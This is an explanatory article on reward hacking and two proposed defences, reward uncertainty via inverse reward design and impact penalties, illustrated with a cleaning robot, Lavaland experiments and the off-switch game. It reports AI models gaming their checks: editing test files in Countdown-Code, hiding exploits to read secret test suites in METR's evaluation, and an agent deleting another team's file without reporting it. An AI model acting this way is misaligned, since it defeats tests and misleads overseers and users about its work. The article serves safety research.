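# Reward uncertainty and impact penalties as defences against reward hacking

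## What is reward hacking, and what are the two defences against it?

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system that learns by trial and error gets a high score without doing what its designer wanted. It can happen whenever the score only approximates the designer's aim, which is nearly always the case in practice. Researchers have proposed many remedies, including two that come from reinforcement learning. Under *reward uncertainty*, the system treats its score as incomplete evidence of what the designer meant and considers several aims the designer might have had. An *impact penalty* keeps the original score but subtracts a penalty for changes the system makes to its surroundings.

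### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program, or a robot controlled by one) acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state after a given action, and a reward function that assigns a number to states or actions. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a vacuuming robot, the state might be its position and the dust on each tile. For a language model that writes software, the state is the text and files so far, an action is the next piece of text or the next command, and the reward often arrives only at the end, when automatic tests pass or fail.

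A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning is a search for the policy that collects the most reward in the long run, and "the long run" needs some care, because rewards from a process with no end could add up to infinity. The standard device is discounting. The designer picks a number γ between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on, which gives the total

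r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *value* of a state under a policy is the average total the agent would collect by following the policy from that state. The *Q-value* of an action is the average total if the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state.

Suppose a robot stands between two rooms. Going left earns 5 points immediately, going right earns 10 points on the next step, and there are no other rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, left has a Q-value of 5 and right has 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot goes right. With γ = 0.4, right is worth only 4, so the robot goes left. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy can choose the action with the highest Q-value in every state, but this maximises the reward it was given even if that reward is the wrong one.

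### The proxy reward and the true reward

The *true reward* is the objective the designer has in mind, which the agent cannot observe. The agent gets a *proxy reward* instead, something a person could write down or a machine could measure. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) gives three examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code.

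Usually nobody can compute the true reward, so the gap between it and the proxy reward is hard to measure. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task where both are easy to compute. A language model receives some numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It works with two files, one holding the problem and the other the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. The model can edit both files, so it can change the target to match an expression it already has, or rewrite the test so that it always reports success. A hack is any attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

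Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the proxy. All eight could have used the loophole, but only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at arithmetic. The researchers then retrained the models that had not cheated, starting with about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, of which roughly 1.2% happened to contain cheating. Several of these models then began cheating during reinforcement learning, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. A flawed proxy therefore does no damage until the agent finds the flaw, and a few demonstrations can make that far more likely.

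A hack is easy to recognise when rewards are either 0 or 1, but harder to recognise when they take many values. Under one formal definition, reward hacking occurs when a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour stops doing so under heavy optimisation.

### Reward hacking and side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) distinguishes two ways a wrong objective leads to harm and illustrates both with an office-cleaning robot.

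In reward hacking, the agent exploits something the proxy measures. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes can make more of them. If the designer rewards the robot for using cleaning supplies, having noticed that clean offices use a lot of them, it can pour bleach down the drain. An agent with enough access could also tamper with the physical device that computes its reward, such as a sensor or a set of transistors. This is usually called wireheading, and Amodei and colleagues thought it a particularly difficult form of reward hacking to avoid.

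Side effects come from what the proxy leaves out. For example, a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and no list will cover everything. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains the problem by splitting the reward into a task part and an environment part. Designers think hard about the task part because the task is why they built the agent. They are more likely to make mistakes in the environment part, which has to cover everything else that could go wrong.

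Reward hacking and side effects overlap, because in both the proxy reward differs from the true reward. The robot that breaks the vase earns full proxy reward but serves the designer badly, which fits a broad definition of reward hacking. Lindner and colleagues define side effects broadly too, and include an agent that exploits a video game's scoring. A single action can also involve both. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a safety test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of ready-made software components. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The deletion freed space, as the task required, but it also caused the other team a loss that the request did not account for.

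Still, the distinction matters when comparing the defences. A robot that closes its eyes has changed almost nothing in the office, while the robot that broke the vase did move the box. An impact penalty, which discourages disturbance, will therefore treat these cases differently from reward uncertainty, which allows for the score being wrong.

### A case from 2026

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden exploits that revealed the contents of a secret test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that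 gave the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted them as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measure of what the model could do.

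A test of this kind shows the behaviour but not which reward caused it. OpenAI did trace one such reward, in a harmless case. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers containing these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality. The mechanism was the ordinary one in reward hacking, since the reward was for playfulness and answers that mentioned goblins scored as playful.

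How often current models cheat depends heavily on the model, its instructions and what it has seen its teammates do. In November 2026 results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on six frontier models and told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

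### The proposals of 2016

Early versions of both defences appear in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and both appear there as remedies for side effects.

The first is an "impact regularizer", or impact penalty. In its crudest form, it penalises the distance between the present state of the world and the state at the start. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the agent would then resist all change, including changes that other people make. A better version compares the future under the agent's plan with the future in which the agent does nothing, so that only the agent's own contribution counts. But doing nothing can be drastic, as when a robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. They therefore suggested comparing with a policy known to be safe, even if it is not very good at the task. All these versions depend on how the designer describes the world and measures distance in it.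 For example, a spinning fan can count as constant or as always changing, depending on the description.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also considers penalising an agent's capacity to have an impact. A cleaning robot should perhaps not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. The paper discusses penalising *empowerment*, which is roughly the amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about its future state. Empowerment is a poor measure of potential impact because it doesn't reflect the size of the consequences. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit, since the agent can only press it or leave it alone. The penalty could also encourage damage, since an agent that loses reward for having options might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

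Reward uncertainty was originally proposed as another way to keep an agent's impact low. The premise is that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so a random change is much more likely to be very bad than very good. Amodei and colleagues proposed giving the agent a probability distribution over reward functions that reflects this asymmetry. The agent would then have reason to avoid large effects without an explicit penalty on them, though it would still need a reference point from which to measure changes, just as an impact penalty does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, described the idea more generally, as having the agent treat the stated reward function as evidence about the true one. It also noted promising results on toy problems from inverse reward design, a Bayesian version of the idea.

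Amodei and colleagues gave a separate list of defences against reward hacking. It includes careful engineering, a cap on the total reward, and trip wires, which are deliberate vulnerabilities that raise an alarm when the agent exploits them. It does not include an impact penalty. The closest item to reward uncertainty is a suggestion to use several proxies for the same aim and combine them by taking the average, the minimum or some quantile, so that an agent has to fool several measures at once. They noted that some bad behaviour may still affect all the proxies in the same way. Using either defence against reward hacking therefore needs a separate argument from the one first made for using it to prevent side effects such as broken vases.

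### A cleaning robot with five plans

We can apply both defences to an invented example in which a robot looks after the floor of an upstairs room. Its proxy reward is the drop in dust measured by its floor sensor, with no penalty when dust rises. The owner's words could also mean "a visibly clean floor and nothing broken". The robot can choose from five plans, each with a proxy score, a score under this second reading, and an impact, which is a number for how much the plan changes the world, whether or not anyone wanted the change.

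| Plan | Proxy score | Score under the second reading | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Tip out the plant pots and vacuum up the soil | 30 | −40 | 8 |
| Alter the sensor | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flush the room from the water main | 20 | 20 | 12 |

The owner wants the robot to clean, but a robot that simply maximises the proxy reward will alter the sensor so that it reports a huge drop in dust while the floor stays as dirty as before. This is reward hacking with hardly any side effect, and its impact is half that of actually cleaning the floor. Tipping out the pots is both reward hacking and a side effect, because the robot makes dirt to earn reward for removing it and wrecks the plants in the process. Flushing the room leaves the floor spotless and breaks nothing in the room, so it scores well on both readings. However, the water runs into the flats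 below, which neither reading covers, so only the impact figure reflects the damage there.

For reward uncertainty to help here, the robot would have to give the second reading enough weight to give up the large proxy scores for the pots and the sensor. It would also need some reason to doubt the flush, on which the two readings agree. An impact penalty would have to be large enough to rule out the pots and the flush, but not so large that the robot prefers to do nothing. The penalty would also have to stop the robot from altering the sensor, even though that disturbs the room less than cleaning does.

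## How can an agent infer what its designer meant by a reward function?

Doubt about the reward can help the cleaning robot only if the robot can consider other interpretations of the reward and estimate how likely each one is. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to get both from the written reward. A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind. If the robot knows those situations, it can work out which parts of the reward the designer had reason to get right and which parts nobody checked.

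### Alice and the lava

In their example, an engineer named Alice wants her robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass where possible. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it.

Alice would have wanted a lava penalty, but there was no lava where she tested the robot, so it would have behaved the same there with or without one. Leaving the penalty out is therefore no evidence that she is indifferent to lava. Her choice of grass weight is evidence of what she wanted, because her test maps had plenty of grass and a badly wrong weight would have sent the robot along visibly wrong routes.

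Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand speech. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The robot similarly considers the other rewards Alice could have written and whether she would have had any reason to prefer them.

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an older way to learn a person's aims, the agent watches demonstrations of good behaviour and infers the reward behind them. A written reward is useful when demonstrations are hard to give. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that nobody can operate a seven-jointed robot arm by controlling its motors directly. People can instead describe what the arm should achieve and leave the motors to a planning program.

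### From the proxy to a probability distribution

The method assumes that rewards are linear. The designer describes each path the robot might take with a list of numbers called features, such as how many dirt cells and grass cells it crosses and whether it reaches the target. The path's reward is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a weight. With weights of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, a path that crosses six dirt cells and two grass cells on its way to the target scores 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2.

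Write w̃ for the weights in the proxy reward and w* for the weights in the true reward. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's paths when it pursues the proxy in the training environment. The true reward that the proxy yields in training is then w*·φ̃, meaning each true weight times its feature, added up. The central assumption is that designers tend to pick proxies that do well by this measure:

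P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability that a designer picks a given proxy rises exponentially with the true reward it produces in training, and the number β sets how steeply. If β is 0, the designer picks proxies at random, and if β is very large, the designer almost always picks the best one.

Bayes' rule turns this around. For each candidate w that might be the true reward, it gives

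P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the *prior*, the probability the robot gave to w before it saw the proxy, and the result is the *posterior*, the probability afterwards. The normalising constant Z(w) measures how good the alternatives were by summing exp(β w·φ) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ is the features each proxy would have led to. Without Z(w), a candidate that awarded a thousand points to every path would seem to explain Alice's choice very well, even though it gave her no reason to prefer any proxy.

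Suppose the cleaning robot's owner tested it in a bare room with the dust sensor sealed, so that it could only clean or do nothing. The owner could have rewarded either a drop in dust, which makes the robot clean, or silence, which makes it do nothing. The owner chose to reward a drop in dust. The robot starts with three equally likely interpretations of what the owner wanted.

| Reading | Score for cleaning | Score for doing nothing | Posterior, β = 0 | Posterior, β = 0.1 | Posterior, β = 0.5 |
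|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lower reading on the dust sensor | 10 | 0 | 33% | 42% | 49.8% |
| A visibly clean floor and nothing broken | 10 | 0 | 33% | 42% | 49.8% |
| A quiet room | −10 | 0 | 33% | 16% | 0.3% |

With β = 0.1, an owner who held either of the first two readings would choose the dust reward with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.73. An owner who wanted quiet would choose it with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰), or about 0.27. Dividing each reading's probability by the sum for all three readings gives the percentages in the table.

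Raising β soon rules out the quiet-room reading. But no value of β can separate the other two, because they give the same scores to everything the robot could do in the test room. Their scores differ for plant pots and for altering the sensor, and the owner's test involved neither. So the robot enters the upstairs room treating the two readings as equally likely, which is the uncertainty it needs there.

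On a map without lava, every path crosses zero lava cells, whichever proxy the robot pursues. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in exp(β w·φ̃) and in every term of Z(w), so it affects neither. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's beliefs about lava don't change.

### Two ways round the normalising constant

Z(w) is very hard to compute in realistic cases. The sum may run over infinitely many proxies, and finding out what each one leads to means solving a planning problem to get the robot's best behaviour under it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

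The first draws a limited number of proxies at random, solves the planning problem once for each, and uses the resulting features φ₁, φ₂ and so on for every candidate. The researchers found that it helped to include the candidate itself among the proxies:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β w·φ_w) + exp(β w·φ₁) + exp(β w·φ₂) + …

where φ_w are the features of the behaviour that w itself would lead to. Hadfield-Menell's thesis suggests why. A sum of exponentials is usually close to its largest term, and no behaviour scores higher under w than the behaviour that is best for w. The price is one more planning problem for each candidate.

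The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over paths, raised to the power β. This turns the formula into one from inverse reinforcement learning. In a standard model from that field, a person demonstrates a path ξ with probability exp(w·φ(ξ)) divided by the sum of that expression over all paths. If the person gives β demonstrations, each with features φ̃, their probabilities multiply to exp(β w·φ̃) divided by that sum raised to the power β. This product is the approximate posterior apart from the prior.

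In effect, the robot works out how it would have behaved in training under Alice's proxy, then infers the reward she intended as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more reliable it assumes she is as a designer, the larger β is. The proxy therefore affects the inference only through the behaviour it produces in the training environment.

If the designer adds the same constant to a feature on every path, neither the exact posterior nor this second approximation changes, because the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. A written reward is therefore evidence about which behaviours are better than others, not about how good any of them is in absolute terms.

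### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid they called Lavaland. The true reward was for reaching a target quickly, keeping off grass and avoiding lava. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. One robot maximised the proxy literally. The others used inverse reward design with one of the two approximations, sampled possible true rewards from the posterior, and planned for the worst case among them. The researchers measured how often each robot entered lava.

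The task had four versions. In the simplest, which represents side effects, the robot has an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. The researchers picked the proxy reward at random. A robot that takes the proxy literally may therefore walk into lava, while one using inverse reward design can tell that training never tested the lava weight.

The version for reward hacking has no lava indicator. The robot has two sensors, each of which reports dirt, grass or target, and in training they always agree. On the test maps, the first sensor reports lava as the target and the second reports it as grass. The proxy reward uses only the first sensor, so a robot that takes it literally heads for the lava whenever it is closer than the real target. The other robots can infer that a reward based on the second sensor would have done just as well in training. Planning for the worst case then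 sends them to the cell that both sensors identify as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to a boat-racing game in which winning and collecting points are correlated until an agent finds a way to collect points without finishing the race. The robot in Lavaland only encounters terrain that one of its sensors misreads, though, whereas the cleaning robot could interfere with a sensor.

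In the two harder versions, the robot sees 50 numbers for each cell instead of terrain indicators. The numbers are drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer intends a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and has forgotten that lava might exist. In one version, the designer takes 1,000 examples of the three known terrains and fits a linear reward directly to the numbers. In the other, the designer trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attaches the reward to the label.

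The paper shows the results in a bar chart without percentages, so only the comparisons are firm. In both simple versions, the robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot, and the researchers describe this avoidance as reliable. The version with raw numbers gave similar results. Many different weightings of the 50 numbers fit the three known terrains equally well but give different values to the unfamiliar pattern that lava produces. Some of these weightings in effect penalise lava, and the worst-case planner acts on those.

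All the robots did much worse with the classifier. The chart's scale stops at 40% of runs for the simple versions and at 80% for the two harder ones. The literal robot does worse because the classifier must assign one of its three labels to lava. If it mistakes one lava cell in twenty for the target, a map with 20 lava cells has a 64% chance of containing at least one false target, and one is enough to attract the robot.

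Inverse reward design does worse for a different reason. It learns from behaviour produced by planning over labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. The inference has to find a linear reward on the raw numbers that explains this behaviour, and also estimate how uncertain that reward is. Finding the reward is much easier when the proxy is already linear in the raw numbers. This is worrying for practical use, because a designer is far more likely to reward what a classifier recognises than to put weights on raw sensor readings.

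The measure also gives a perfect score to a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar, even if it takes a long detour or never reaches its destination. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. No person wrote any of the proxies, so the Lavaland experiments don't test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the model assumes.

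### One reward for each environment

A follow-up did involve people. Designers often tune a reward until it works in one environment, find that it now fails in another, and go back and forth. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and used the same inference to combine them. If the designer writes each proxy with only the true reward and that one environment in mind, the probabilities multiply:

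P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w)

where each factor is the earlier observation model, applied to its own environment. A candidate now has to explain all n choices. One environment may settle how much the designer dislikes grass compared with dirt, and another how much they dislike gravel compared with grass. Terrain that appears in none of the environments stays as uncertain as before.

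Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people online to set reward weights with sliders for five grid maps, either one map at a time or all five together. In a second study, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. The researchers measured the time taken and the *regret*, the true reward the robot loses in new environments compared with the best it could have done. Across the two studies, setting weights for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average and produced 69.8% less regret than setting them for all environments together. People also found it much easier.

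In these studies the robot planned with the average of the posterior, so its plans didn't account for the posterior's uncertainty. The gain therefore came from better inference, which means treating a reward as evidence can help even an agent that isn't cautious about what it doesn't know. The researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single reward that people had written for all five grid maps, which lowered its regret too, but by less than separate design did.

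In further grid studies over a wider range of maps, separate design gave smaller gains, cutting time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6%. It helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five on every map, the designer still has to consider them all at once, and with only two, the choice is trivial with either method. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. People took longer on maps where few rewards produce the desired path, but these maps were more informative, because a reward that works there is probably close to the true one.

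Ratner and colleagues showed the participants the path the robot should take and asked them to reproduce it. Giving everyone the same goal made the results comparable, but it also removed much of the difficulty of real reward design, where designers have to work out what they want.

The choice of environments also matters. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that picks the next environment for the designer to consider. In simulation, it beat both random choice and a rule that favoured difficult environments. Some of the most useful environments counted as easy under simple rules of thumb.

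### Where the assumptions can fail

Linear rewards are the most obvious restriction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They mention the case of a robot that describes terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue. On the Lavaland maps, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow. If these are pure colours, yellow is red plus green, so any linear reward must give the target the lava score plus the grass score. If lava and grass are both bad, the target scores worse than either. No candidate in the set can therefore penalise both and still favour reaching the target, however much evidence the robot gets.

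The method also requires the agent to know the training environment and that the designer wrote the reward for that environment. Other theories don't link the two this way. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent acts. Under that assumption, an agent couldn't learn anything about a gap in its reward from knowing where the designer had tested it. This may describe a reward copied from an earlier project better than the example of Alice's careful tests does.

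A more serious difficulty arises when the hack is already possible in training. The observation model assumes that the designer knew fairly well how the robot would behave there and was broadly content with it. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner left the sensor unsealed in the test room. A robot rewarded for a drop in dust would then alter the sensor, which scores 50 if the owner cares only about the sensor's output and 0 if the owner wants a clean floor. With β = 0.1, the first kind of owner would choose the dust reward over silence with probability 0.99, and the second kind with probability 0.5. The posterior now favours the first kind by about two to one, so the robot has taken the owner's oversight as evidence that the owner wanted the sensor altered.

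Inverse reward design is therefore suited to hacks that first become possible after training, in situations the designer never considered. It does not protect against a hack that was already possible during training but that the designer did not foresee, and it may make matters worse. The Countdown-Code task had a loophole of this second kind, which let language models edit the file that tested their answers.

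Combining several proxies doesn't help with this, because the formula treats each one as an independent choice. Chance errors in different proxies tend to cancel out, but the formula counts a mistake the designer repeats as new evidence each time. If the owner overlooks the sensor in five test rooms, odds of two to one become about 31 to one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said in 2017 that their error model was simple, and that they planned to study systematic errors and test the models on people.

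Real designers probably do make systematic errors. Booth and colleagues showed in 2023 that experienced practitioners struggle to design rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, a small game in which an agent has to find food and water. The game was therefore a natural choice for *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which studies how practitioners choose between rewards.

An agent that infers a reward from human behaviour can get it badly wrong if its model of how people act is mistaken. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, in the worst case, a single pair of rewards can break any guarantee, if a person pursuing one behaves just as the mistaken model predicts for someone pursuing a very different one. The prospects are better if such pairs are rare. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*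 (2024) argues informally that if true rewards tend to be simple, and the agent looks for simple rewards, then a model that is robust for simple rewards is enough to bring it close to the truth with high probability. These results concern demonstrations, but they also bear on inverse reward design, whose second approximation treats a proxy as a set of demonstrations. A good prior could thus make up for some errors in the model of the designer.

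### Larger tests

Few experiments have tested inverse reward design beyond small grids and a simulated arm. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extended the method by asking the designer questions. A later project, *Risk Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, asked about several environments at once and came close to the best possible performance after about 30 updates, compared with about 50 for the 2018 method. But it used a 12-by-12 grid, and a program that already knew the true reward answered the questions.

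Since 2024, most research on flawed rewards has pursued approaches other than inferring what the designer meant. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for instance, aims to weaken the agent's learning wherever the proxy probably differs a lot from the true reward.

The amount of computation required is one likely reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified the need to solve planning problems during inference as a bottleneck, and hoped that approximate planning or learned shortcuts would ease it. With 100 sampled proxies and 1,000 candidate rewards, the sampling method requires solving 1,100 planning problems. A computer can solve each one very quickly on a small grid, but for a language model each would be a separate reinforcement learning run.

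## What does an agent do differently when it is unsure of its reward?

Inverse reward design gives an agent a probability distribution over reward functions. This uncertainty changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent is averse to risk or can learn more about its reward. An agent that maximises expected reward and cannot learn more acts exactly as if it were certain that its reward function was the average of the distribution.

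### Acting on the average reward

Suppose the cleaning robot gives 80% probability to the proxy (a drop in dust on its sensor) and 20% to the second reading (a visibly clean floor with nothing broken). Each plan's expected score is 0.8 times its proxy score plus 0.2 times its score under the second reading.

| Plan | Proxy score | Score under the second reading | Expected score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
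| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tip out the plant pots and vacuum up the soil | 30 | −40 | 16 | −40 |
| Alter the sensor | 50 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Flush the room from the water main | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Altering the sensor still scores highest, at 40. It would score highest even if the robot thought the two readings equally likely, by 25 to 20. The robot stops choosing it only when the probability it assigns to the proxy falls below 40%, and then it floods the room instead of cleaning it.

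This happens because averages are linear. If a policy produces average features φ, its expected reward under the robot's beliefs is

P(w₁) × w₁·φ + P(w₂) × w₂·φ + … = w̄·φ

where w̄ is the average of the candidate weights, with each candidate counted according to its probability. Only w̄ appears on the right. A robot with widely spread beliefs and a robot that is certain of w̄ therefore rank all policies in the same order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point in an appendix to their work on inverse reward design, and note that planning this way ignores the uncertainty they had worked so hard to obtain.

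Inference can still help such an agent by moving the average closer to the true reward, as it did in Ratner's experiments. But if the average still favours a hack, the agent's uncertainty doesn't make it less likely to choose the hack.

### Planning for the worst case

A risk-averse planner compares plans by their scores under the worst candidate reward, or nearly the worst. In the table, altering the sensor scores 0 at worst and tipping out the pots scores −40, so the robot rejects both. It picks the flush, which scores 20 under either candidate, and the water runs into the flats below. Worst-case planning protects against a harm only if at least one candidate reward counts it as a harm.

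The Lavaland robots planned for the worst of a sample of rewards, which can be done in two ways. The robot can total a path's reward under each sampled candidate and take the lowest total, or it can take the lowest reward at each step and add those up. Suppose a path crosses one patch of gravel and one of moss. One candidate gives −5 for gravel and +5 for moss, and another gives the reverse. The first method scores the path 0, because it totals 0 under both candidates. The stepwise method scores it −10, because it counts −5 for each patch. The stepwise method is more cautious because the worst candidate can change along the way.

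In a trial before their main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the stepwise version substantially more robust. They suspected this was because the robot had only a limited sample of possible rewards. Taking the minimum at each step lets different sampled rewards penalise different dangerous terrains, whereas taking it over a whole path requires a single sampled reward to penalise them all.

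Unlike maximising expected reward, worst-case planning also needs a reference point. A written reward only ranks behaviours, so each candidate's zero is arbitrary. In the table, doing nothing scores 0 on both readings. If we instead measure every plan against altering the sensor, we subtract 50 from each proxy score and leave the scores under the second reading unchanged. The flush then scores −30 and 20, cleaning scores −40 and 10, and altering the sensor scores 0 on both. The worst-case planner now alters the sensor, although the owner's preferences have not changed. It will choose whichever plan is set to zero unless another plan scores higher under every candidate.

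Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. If the initial state is given zero reward, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. If the average features from training are given zero reward, it tends to do what it would have done in training. The third option compares each path with all other available paths under the same candidate reward function. The training average did best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps and usually contained a familiar kind of route. The researchers expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

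A cautious robot also turns down good things, such as the unexpected pot of gold. *Risk Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* uses the term "blindness to success" for an extreme form of this, in which the agent ignores its goal and stays in states it considers safe. The project compared worst-case planning with a planner that takes the average reward and subtracts a coefficient times the variance, which measures how much the candidates disagree. A coefficient of 1 gave the best balance of reward and certainty. With a coefficient of 100, or with worst-case planning over 100 sampled rewards, the robot stayed close to its starting point. Caution reduced the reward most while the agent was still unsure, and the loss shrank abruptly once the agent had nearly identified the true reward.

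A variance penalty can also make an agent choose a plan that is worse under every candidate reward function, which worst-case planning never does. Suppose two equally likely candidates give a plan 10 and 20. Its average is 15 and its variance is 25, so with a coefficient of 1 it scores −10. The agent would instead choose a plan that is certain to get −5, because that plan has no variance and scores −5.

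### Asking the designer

An agent that is unsure of its reward can also do better by asking a question before it acts. Suppose the cleaning robot can ask the owner which reading is right, but loses 1 point for the interruption. If the owner confirms the proxy, the robot alters the sensor and scores 50. If the owner chooses the second reading, the robot flushes the room and scores 20. The expected score is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 43, compared with 40 for acting at once.

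Asking the owner is useful because the answer might change the robot's plan. As the robot's belief in the proxy rises, a change of plan becomes less likely, and above 95% the expected gain is too small to justify asking. A robot that is 96% sure of the wrong interpretation will therefore alter the sensor without asking. Even a truthful answer doesn't protect the flats downstairs, because the owner can only choose between two interpretations that both leave them out.

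*Active Inverse Reward Design* illustrates how an agent can choose its questions with the example of a program that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. Her reward penalises price and stopovers, but she forgot to penalise overnight flights. She doesn't notice, because in training the program correctly buys a $7 nonstop daytime flight. Ordinary inverse reward design can't detect the omission either, because her reward shows only that the $7 flight was the best one available. The active version asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would make the program buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it buy an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't want either flight in practice, but choosing the second reward shows how much she dislikes flying at night.

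The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain. This is its uncertainty about which answer Alice will give, minus the uncertainty that would remain given her true reward. The subtraction excludes questions whose answers are hard to predict only because Alice hardly cares either way.

The researchers tested the method on simulated flights with 20 features each and on a 10-by-10 grid, with 20 questions per experiment. After as few as five randomly chosen questions with small sets of options, the agent behaved better in new environments than it did with ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing questions for how informative they were improved the results substantially. The agent planned with its average reward, so all of the gain came from better information rather than caution. However, a program simulated Alice's answers with the same formula that the agent used to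 interpret them, which made the test about as favourable as possible. Like ordinary inverse reward design, the method can't learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment.

The batch version deals with this by continuing to ask questions in the environments the agent meets after training. It recovered the true reward exactly, which the single-environment method never did. This took 10 updates in one set-up, and about 40 when each batch introduced features the agent had not seen before. Each update uses one answer for one environment, so even on a small grid a person would have to make dozens of judgements, each about the behaviour that several rewards produce.

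### The off switch

People can also correct an agent without being asked, by switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would let them. The robot has a plan whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know. It can carry out the plan at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait, and the human then either allows the plan or switches the robot off.

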